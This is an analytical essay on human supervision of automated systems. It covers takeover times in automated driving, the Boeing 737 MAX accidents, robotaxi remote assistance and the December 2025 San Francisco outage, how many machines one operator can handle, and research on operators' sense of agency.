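In the break-even case, the person is there to recover from failures. Many organisations also ask people to review each decision because they assume a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. People with AI usually did better than people without it, so an organisation that made only that comparison would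 have considered the combination a success.

Across the experiments, people and AI together did better than people alone when people were the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A plausible reason for the difference is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. Combinations also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions.

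The AI systems in those experiments are now several generations old, and the balance has since shifted. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported on a study published in *Science* that month. The company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

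These figures show how hard it would be for a physician to improve on the system's accuracy, though not how well a physician would do with its help. The system would misdiagnose 170 of every 1,000 hard cases. If a reviewing physician corrected a third of those errors but also overturned more than about 7% of the system's 830 correct diagnoses, accuracy would fall. To improve accuracy, the physician would therefore have to be right fairly often about cases that most physicians get wrong.

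One response is to let the machine decide alone. That makes sense if the person adds no information and the comparison reflects the real work, but such comparisons often don't. A simulated patient supplies an answer or a test result on request, while in a clinic somebody has to notice that a patient is in pain, or that an answer doesn't fit with what the family has described. A physician could contribute a great deal by gathering this information without second-guessing the machine's diagnosis.

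Dividing the work by stage is therefore likely to work better than having the physician repeat the machine's analysis. The physician might examine the patient and the system make the diagnosis. The physician and patient might then choose a treatment together, since the choice also depends on which risks the patient is willing to take. A physician who knew something the system had not received could add it and ask for a new diagnosis. This would use the physician's knowledge without requiring the physician to have better overall judgement than the system. The studies by Vaccaro and colleagues and by Microsoft do not test this arrangement, and the hospital would still need a plan for when the system is down.

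### Who moves the dividing line

A designer can fix the division of work in advance or let it change during the task. Adaptable automation lets the operator change it, as when a pilot switches off the autopilot. With adaptive automation, the machine changes it, for example by taking over a task when the operator seems overloaded.

A fixed division makes it clear who is doing what, but it may suit quiet periods better than emergencies. Adaptable automation lets operators decide how much the machine does, so they can use what they know about the situation and practise when they have time. But they often have to make this extra decision when they are busiest, and they may misjudge how much help they need. Adaptive automation makes the decision for them, but it has to detect overload correctly, and it can surprise operators who have not noticed that a task is now theirs.

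Adaptive help can reduce or increase an operator's workload, depending on which task it supports. In one simulator experiment, 60 students directed an unmanned vehicle along a route, looked for armed people on its video feed and watched a map for changes. Steering took little of their attention compared with watching the video and the map. Some students had a sound that signalled changes on the map, and others had automatic steering. The help was either always on or came on only when the map became busier. Switching the sound on and off this way reduced workload, but doing the same with the steering increased it. Perhaps automatic steering saved less effort than students needed to adjust to it switching on and off.

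Several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels of automation, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration working group cited by Jamieson and Skraaning. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director independently, so the combinations did not fit a single scale from less to more automation. The airlines then revised their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

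All these arrangements give a task to one party at a time, which researchers call traded control. With shared control, both act at once. In a car, for example, the driver and the computer can both turn the steering wheel, and each senses the other's force. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, trace their disagreement over the two approaches through ten years of classroom debates. Shared control keeps the driver physically involved, which should help if continuing to act matters most. But the driver never gets the rest that automation could provide, and may not be able to tell how much of the steering the car is doing.

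### Levels for AI agents

Recent schemes for AI agents resemble Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Besides the collaborator, approver and observer, the user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* include an "operator", who directs the work, and a "consultant", who gives the agent advice and preferences when it asks. The names make it easy to explain what the user of a product has to do, but a single label has the limitation that the airlines discovered. The same agent might edit files freely, ask before sending an email and have no access to payments, which makes its user an observer of the editing and an approver of the emails.

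The four stages give a fuller description. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website is slow and fix it. The agent reads the logs, identifies a faulty database query, proposes a change and makes it once a programmer approves. The agent acquires and analyses the information by itself, and the programmer is involved only in the last two stages. If the company wanted the programmer to understand the fault, it could ask for the programmer's diagnosis before showing the agent's, or have the programmer write the change.

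Approving a change involves a person much less than choosing it does. In the Berlin study, the students with the acting aid also had to confirm the computer's plan before it acted, yet they were the ones who had trouble when the aid broke down. They had only a few hours' experience with one simulator, so the finding may not apply to programmers. But it is a reason to doubt that requiring approval keeps people able to do the work, even if it gives them a chance to stop the agent.

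The division can also change from one action to the next. The arrangement is adaptable if users choose which actions need their permission, and adaptive if a program requests permission only for actions it classifies as risky. This adaptive arrangement doesn't account for how busy the user is, so an agent could send five requests in a minute to someone who has time to read only one. A system that also measured the user's workload could delay some requests until the user had time, provided the work could wait.

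How much the older findings apply depends on what happens when an agent fails. The meta-analysis measured how well people did a task by hand after the automation broke down completely, but programmers can usually wait for a stopped agent to restart. The pilots who received wrong advice about ice are a closer comparison, because an agent's wrong diagnosis can look as convincing as a correct one. A company deciding how much to delegate should therefore measure how often its programmers accept a wrong diagnosis, as well as how well they work without the agent.

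## Taking control back, from one machine or from many

However an organisation divides the work, it usually leaves a person with the right to overrule the machine, but that right is of little use if the person can't exercise it in time. Authority is the right to decide what the machine does, and ability is having the information, skill, equipment and time to carry out a decision. People have actual control to the extent that their actions determine what the machine does. A driver asleep in an automated car has authority over the brakes but can't use them. A child in the passenger seat who can reach the steering wheel has some ability to steer, but isn't authorised to.

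### From the alarm to steady control

A takeover is a transfer of control from machine to person, whether planned or sudden. Suppose a car is driving itself while the driver reads a phone, and a lorry has broken down ahead. The driver has to notice the alarm, look up, understand that the lorry is not moving, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act. The driver then has to stabilise the car, for example by straightening it in the new lane without swerving into the next one. These steps can overlap, since many people reach for the wheel before they have decided what to do.

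Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. They defined takeover time as the time from the alarm, or from the event if there was no alarm, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

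Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, with these average differences:

| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Alarm, compared with no alarm | −0.58 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |

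Drivers took longer to take back control when they had more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. With time to spare, a sensible driver checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. This may also be why age had no clear effect, although older people generally have slower reactions. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is therefore a poor measure of how fast people can respond.

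Takeover time is also a poor measure of how safely drivers take over, because it ends at the driver's first input and leaves out stabilising the car. Several of the studies found that drivers with little time or a demanding task reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard, so a short takeover time can just mean that the driver was in an emergency.

Real drivers may well respond more slowly than the average in these studies. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and people responded one second faster on their second attempt. Someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for a year has had no such practice. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, and Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than typical ones.

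### Seven seconds at 120 km/h

The time budget is the time between the alarm and a moment, such as a collision, when the automation can no longer cope. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier reviews on how long it should be. Less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver according to one, and ten seconds is adequate according to another. They decline to recommend a safe figure because they had only averages.

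At 120 km/h, a car travels 33.3 metres per second, so it covers about 233 metres in seven seconds. The distance it needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × time before braking + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Hard braking might slow the car by 7 metres per second every second on a dry road and by 4 on a wet one. Once the driver brakes, the car then needs another 79 metres to stop on the dry road or 139 metres on the wet one. If the obstacle is 233 metres away when the alarm sounds:

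| Driver brakes after | Distance left | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 143 m | Stops | Stops with 4 m to spare |
| 4 seconds | 100 m | Stops | Hits the obstacle |
| 5 seconds | 67 m | Hits the obstacle | Hits the obstacle |

The first row is close to the average takeover time, and the second to that average plus the delay from holding a phone. The driver who waits five seconds on a dry road still hits the obstacle at about 48 km/h. The table also assumes that drivers brake as hard as they can from the first moment, which many don't. Steering around the obstacle may take less distance, but the driver first has to check whether the next lane is free.

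A better alarm can save only part of the time drivers spend noticing the problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors so that drivers have enough time. At this speed, each extra second of warning requires another 33 metres of range.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX show that pilots can have the authority to overrule a machine without being able to do so. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the main wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots were allowed to overrule MCAS by moving the stabiliser back with electric switches on the control column, or by cutting off the stabiliser's motor and turning a wheel by hand.

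On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The crew never cut off the motor, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing's manuals did not mention MCAS, and the false readings had also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude.

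Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut off the motor and reached their destination. Taking control back was possible, but a safe design can't depend on every crew managing it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

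On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut off the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had advised after the first accident. But MCAS had already moved the stabiliser, and with the engines still at take-off thrust, the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

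Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 final report. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that it was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. Even if that is right, a crew could regain control with those procedures only if they diagnosed the fault among several alarms and responded correctly before the aircraft gained too much speed.

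Boeing's redesign addressed this problem. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they detect a steep angle, and cannot push the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up with the control column. The last change lets pilots keep control of the aircraft even before they understand what is wrong.

### Helping a vehicle from a distance

Pilots and drivers take over the one machine they are sitting in, while companies that run driverless vehicles employ people in an office to help many vehicles. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) classify this help by how the vehicle uses the person's input. In remote driving, the input goes directly to the controls, such as the steering and brakes. In remote assistance, the vehicle uses the input to interpret its surroundings or plan its path, and keeps driving itself. Remote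 monitoring means watching data from the vehicle without intervening. Some researchers count monitoring as a third kind of remote operation, but Shi and colleagues treat it as part of the other two.

A person can use the same desk equipment to assist a car or to drive it remotely. For example, if a car cannot distinguish whether a dark patch ahead is a shadow or an object, an assistant might respond by steering straight over the patch on a screen. This is still assistance if the car uses the movement only as information that the patch is safe to cross.

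Assistants who never touch the controls can still have a great deal of actual control. When an assistant tells a car it can drive through an area where its sensors detected an object, the car may ignore the object. Shi and colleagues warn that a car directed outside the conditions it was designed for cannot reliably avoid a collision. In such cases, they say the assistant must keep watching.

### How many machines one person can handle

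Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can handle. Suppose a machine can run alone for a time *N*, and then needs the operator for a time *I*. Each cycle lasts *N* + *I*, and the machine occupies the operator for only *I* of it. The number of machines the operator can serve in one cycle is therefore:

fan-out = (*N* + *I*) ÷ *I* = *N* ÷ *I* + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help, one person can handle ten drones, helping one while the other nine fly.

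This is an upper limit, reached only if the drones need help one after another and the operator moves between them instantly. If the operator needs 5 seconds to work out what each drone is doing, every intervention takes 15 seconds and fan-out drops to seven.

The formula also ignores how well the operator does the job. A programmer whose coding agents each work for 20 minutes, and who spends five minutes reviewing each result, can handle five agents. If the programmer skims each result in one minute, fan-out rises to 21. A manager who judged supervisors by how many agents they ran would reward them for checking less.

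Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, tested six experienced drone pilots with simulated fleets that inspected buildings. The drones flew by themselves, but the pilots had to deal with problems such as a lost GPS signal. They could also fly one drone by hand while the others carried on or held their position. Xu and colleagues paused each seven-minute mission three times to ask about the situation, and found these averages:

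| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating (maximum 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Most of the loss of awareness came when the fleet grew from five to ten drones, while output per drone barely changed. It fell with 15 drones, but this may have had little to do with the pilots, because the larger fleet had covered about 480 of the site's 532 inspection points, leaving few to inspect.

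The figures are rough because they come from only six pilots, but the pilots' accounts help to explain them. Several said that following 15 drones in detail took too much attention. With large fleets, one stopped trying to improve routes and concentrated on keeping the drones safe. Another, a licensed pilot, would be comfortable flying five in the real world but would fly 15 only in a simulator.

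### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Robotaxi companies run far more vehicles per remote agent, because the agents don't try to follow every vehicle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. When a car's software can't interpret a situation with confidence, it sends a request. Any available agent with the right training answers, and the software determines whether to use the answer.

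Waymo doesn't publish how long an average request takes or how busy its agents are. If a request takes 30 seconds and agents are busy 70% of the time, each agent can answer 84 requests an hour, and 70 agents can answer 5,880. That is about two per vehicle per hour. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 an hour, so the agents could answer about one request for every four miles driven.

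This is an estimate of how much help the agents could give, and the cars may need much less. The estimate could be too high, because the 70 agents include a team that handles collisions and emergency services and may have less time for routine requests.

A shared pool of agents works well as long as the cars need help at unrelated times, because a busy hour in Phoenix would usually coincide with a quiet one somewhere else. With 70 agents at 70% utilisation, an average of 49 would be busy. That number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about seven (the square root of 49), so all 70 would rarely be busy at once.

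### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

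According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights had failed by noon without causing the cars much trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for answers. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

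The remaining stops did more harm than one would expect from their number. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), describes a city hearing in March at which officials discussed at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

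A rough calculation with the staffing and assumptions above shows how such a queue can form. Ordinary requests leave 30% of the agents' time free, enough for another 42 requests a minute. Suppose 400 cars in a blacked-out area each reach a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and ask for confirmation. With that free time, the agents need about 9.5 minutes to answer 400 requests. Each car therefore drives for two minutes, waits for seven, and then gets an answer that takes half a minute. The 400 cars are only 13% of the fleet, and there are still 43 cars per agent, as on any other day.

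Waymo would need about 46 more agents on duty to shorten the wait to half a minute, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper, and Waymo has mainly done that. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there request confirmation less often, and it gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise. These changes should help in the next power cut. But an earthquake could cause a surge of requests about something else, and at the hearing Waymo's representatives declined to say when they would increase capacity.

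More agents would not have solved every problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and losing those networks can cut cars off from the people meant to help them. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Stopping to wait for help is cautious for one car, but dozens of cars doing so can block a street.

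Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline partly supports this view, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. But the software determined how often the cars requested help, so management and software can't be fully separated as causes.

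### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office in March, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often these staff intervene. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. Waymo also withheld its ratios of operators to vehicles. Dividing its 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives only an average, which doesn't show how many agents are available to one city on a Saturday evening.

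Waymo argued that the number of requests would mislead people, because the car resolves most of them before an agent answers. That is a good reason to also publish the number of requests in which an agent's answer changed what the car did. Markey had asked for that figure too. Without either figure, outsiders cannot calculate fan-out or judge how large a surge the staff could handle.

Remote driving is rare. Tesla describes it in its letter as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, but told Markey that nobody had used it outside training. These takeovers are much easier than the motorway case because, at such low speeds, a remote driver who is unsure can usually leave the car where it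 is for a few more seconds.

Markey's office also criticised the companies for large differences in latency, the delay in sending data between a car and its remote staff. One-way averages ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Latency matters a great deal for remote driving, because a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. It probably matters less when agents only give advice, since they take seconds to look at the scene and answer. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, and their delay is only a tenth of a second longer than that of its American staff. A more serious question is whether they know American traffic rules well enough, because Waymo trains them on local rules but does not require a US driving licence.

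All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of a case the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it wrong information. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests a limit to the safeguard. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer when it requested help because its own software was uncertain.

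Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry's practices and began work on a bill to regulate them.

### When the car does not ask for help

Even so, Waymo found that its robotaxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, in an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The figure covers the cars and their remote staff together, so it does not show how much the staff contribute.

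A good average can hide a specific weakness. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had driven into construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, the second time that year it had halted them in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo says nobody was hurt. By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

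Remote assistance is poorly suited to errors of this kind because it usually relies on the machine for the first step of a takeover, noticing that something is wrong. If a car's software classifies a closed lane as open, the car may not request help, and Waymo's agents do not watch cars that haven't requested it. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that its staff do monitor the fleet. They might catch some errors that a car misses, but they would have to spot a rare mistake among many cars that are driving normally, a task that people do poorly.

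## The operator's sense of being in control

A remote assistant can determine what a driverless car does without touching its controls, but may not feel in control of it. The sense of agency is a person's experience of causing and controlling their own actions and the effects. Many researchers suspect that people who don't feel in control of a machine they are supervising will watch it less carefully and feel less responsible for what it does.

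### Felt and actual control

People can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they are a central cause of what happens, as *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) points out. That gives four combinations:

| | Has control | Does not have control |
|---|---|---|
| Feels in control | A crane operator lowers a load with a joystick | A plant operator turns a knob that the controller now ignores, and the temperature happens to change as intended |
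| Does not feel in control | A remote assistant's answer sends a car through a junction, but the assistant thinks of it as just answering a question | A worker on a platform watches an automated train and has no way to stop it |

The operator whose knob does nothing feels in control because the temperature matches what they expected. According to the comparator model, long the leading theory of the sense of agency, the feeling comes from a match between what people predict and what they then perceive. The mistake becomes harmful when the temperature climbs and the operator wastes time turning the knob.

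The sense of agency also differs from job autonomy and from trust in the machine. A forklift driver whose manager dictates every trip has little job autonomy but may feel fully in control of the truck. A train passenger can trust the train completely without feeling that they are driving it.

### Asking people, and timing them

The simplest way to measure the sense of control is to ask people how much control they felt, usually on a numbered scale. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them.

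The other common measure is based on intentional binding, in which people judge the interval between their own action and its effect as shorter than it was. In the original method, participants watch a fast clock hand and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. They first judge each event alone, as a baseline, and then judge them when the key press causes the tone. Suppose the tone follows the key press by 250 milliseconds. If a person places the key press 20 milliseconds later than in the baseline and the tone 40 milliseconds earlier, the perceived interval shrinks to 190 milliseconds, and the binding is 60 milliseconds.

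Many experiments use a quicker method and ask people to estimate the whole interval. In that case:

binding = estimate without a voluntary action − estimate with one

This measure is attractive because participants don't know they are reporting on their sense of control, so they are less able to give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

### An aircraft with four levels of automation

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) was the first study to apply both measures to automation. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in flying aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. On each trial, another aircraft appeared on their path and the computer circled it in red. The participant or the computer then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button, which turned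 on a green light and made a short sound. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants then estimated the delay between the button press and the message.

| Level | Chooses heading | Sets heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Participant | Participant |
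| Automatic decision and setting | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each participant did nine trials at each level of automation, with the levels in random order. After each set of trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The interval estimates grew longer and the ratings fell with each increase in automation. Berberian and colleagues interpret this as a gradual loss of the sense of agency.

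The first three levels are the most informative because participants pressed the same button at the end of each. The press alone therefore can't explain the differences between them, which suggests that choosing and setting the heading contributed to the sense of having caused the result. Under full automation, participants pressed nothing and timed the delay from the green light instead, so that condition differs in more than the amount of automation.

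Other parts of the result are weaker. The level of automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task, but they had not predicted this. They also report an average correlation of −0.84 between each person's interval estimates and ratings. However, each correlation rests on four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly. Participants could also see how much the computer was doing at each level, and their ratings could reflect that knowledge.

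### Help that increases the feeling of control

Automation that improves a person's own movements can have the opposite effect. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had 60 people use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer secretly reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. A movement that would have put the cursor 100 pixels off target put it 67 pixels off with 33% automation and 10 pixels off with 90%. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had had over the cursor.

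At 33% automation, people felt more in control than when they did everything themselves. Their ratings of control did not differ significantly from the manual level between 66% and 90% automation, and fell below it only at 95% and above. Their ratings of their own performance rose well above the manual level. Ueda and colleagues suggest that people attributed the good results to themselves until the cursor's movements differed too much from those of their hands. They also cite an experiment in which people still felt more control over an assisted task after the experimenters had told them about the assistance, so the effect may not depend on hiding it.

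Evidence from binding shows a similar pattern. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people point and click. Participants kept their sense of agency up to a certain level of help. The aircraft study probably found a loss of agency at every level because its automation took over whole steps, whereas participants with a joystick or mouse kept moving throughout.

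Ueda and colleagues conclude that letting operators contribute a little may be enough to preserve their sense of agency, and that this could help prevent the out-of-the-loop problem. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. At 90% automation, participants felt about as much in control as when steering unaided, but the same hand movements would have produced ten times the visible error if the help had suddenly stopped. In the example recordings, a participant's own tracking also drifted further from the target as the help increased. A design like this could make operators feel in control when they are not, which is the most deceptive combination in the table.

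### A stronger sense of agency with a worse assistant

The machine's reliability also affects the operator's sense of control. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, studied 34 people who had to avoid a drifting cloud of dots by pressing a left or right arrow key. Sometimes they chose the key, and sometimes they had to press the one the computer chose. A sound followed the key press, and they estimated the delay between the two. The computer's advice had low, medium or high reliability, and on half of the trials it displayed how confident it was.

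When the computer assistant displayed its confidence, participants underestimated the delay by an average of 184 milliseconds with the least reliable assistant and 121 with the most reliable. Without that display, reliability made no difference. Having to press the key the computer had chosen did not weaken the effect. The average underestimate was 151 milliseconds for forced choices and 137 for free ones.

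If shorter estimates indicate a stronger sense of agency, people felt most in control with the worst assistant. Yet they rated the most reliable one as more useful and satisfying, and agreed with its choices more often. This is good evidence that the sense of agency is separate from confidence in the machine. Vantrepotte and colleagues think people put more effort into the task when they saw that the assistant was unsure, and that the time estimates reflected this effort. If so, a designer who tried only to maximise binding might make the assistant worse.

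### Whether binding measures agency at all

Some researchers think that binding comes from perceiving one event as the cause of another, and that the person's intention adds little or nothing. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, reanalysed their own virtual reality experiment, in which a light bulb lit up after one of three events: the participant pressed a key, the experimenter pushed the participant's finger onto the key, or the unlit bulb appeared. People judged the interval between the event and the light as shorter after either kind of key press than after the bulb's appearance. The analysis favoured no difference between the voluntary and forced presses.

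Defenders of the measure rely on earlier experiments with the opposite result. *Beyond the “urge to move”* describes binding as absent when someone else moves a person's finger or when magnetic stimulation of the brain makes it move. *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* holds that binding requires both causation and intention, and also depends on whether people believe they are the agent. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* responds that those experiments used flawed methods, and that newer ones found comparable binding without intention.

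A third finding doesn't fully support either side. *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* reports binding when people watch somebody else's intentional movement. The intention that seems to matter there is the other person's, so a supervisor could show binding for a colleague's action.

Kong and colleagues also object that people misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so an estimate is evidence of binding only when compared with a matching condition with no voluntary action. Neither the aircraft experiment nor the one with unreliable assistants had such a baseline for each condition. The estimates did change with automation or reliability, but changes in attention or in how predictable the message was could explain this. Simple causation is a poor explanation for differences between the first three levels of the aircraft task, because the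 participant's button press caused the manoeuvre in all of them. Given this dispute, interval estimates are weak evidence about supervisors' sense of agency unless other measures agree with them.

### Telling a computer what to do

People who work with AI agents mostly give instructions whose effects may come much later. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, tested a very simple version of this with 47 people who gave usable results. Participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a cartoon ghost moved that way and gained or lost points. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

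The interval estimates indicated binding between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement, whether or not the participant had chosen the direction. In their ratings, however, people mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and that they had not when the computer had chosen it. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility cannot rely on an instinctive feeling of control and should prompt users to reflect on what they have caused.

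The ratings seem more secure than the timing result. Didion and colleagues first adjusted the estimates for the length of the interval, which makes the errors average about zero over the whole experiment. If one interval comes out below zero, the other is almost bound to come out above it. The second interval also began with the computer's voice rather than an action by the participant. As the researchers acknowledge, moving a ghost is very different from asking an agent to reorganise a company's files.

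Studies of AI writing tools have relied on self-reports. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people felt less agency and control when they replied to emails by answering an AI system's questions than when they prompted it themselves or wrote without AI. The effect was large, though the reported statistics imply only 12 participants. Some of the writers interviewed in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) felt in control because they could edit what the AI wrote, and one pointed to having deleted a few sentences. People's sense of control may therefore depend less on how much of the work they do than on whether they start it and can change it. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) argues that felt agency cannot be calculated from the division of labour, and measures it separately from ownership, the feeling that a work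 is one's own, and authorship, the willingness to claim public credit for it.

The power to edit can be a poor guide to actual control, because people may approve work that does something they didn't intend. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants could read, run and change all of the code, but they left 43 of 71 such defects in place. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The experiment did not measure the sense of agency, which differs from confidence in the result, since people can doubt a result they fully controlled.

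Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more revealing. These averaged 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues found the same difference within individuals, among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another. A company that wants to know whether its programmers are in control of an agent may learn more by asking what they checked than how sure they are.

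### Does losing the feeling make people worse supervisors?

Wen and colleagues suggest that drivers who lose their sense of agency over a car may disengage from driving and rely too much on the automation. Others add that these drivers will feel less responsible. The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others.

Experiments show that some automation weakens the operator's sense of agency. This happened in the aircraft task when a computer took over whole steps, but in the joystick task only when the computer corrected nearly all of the error.

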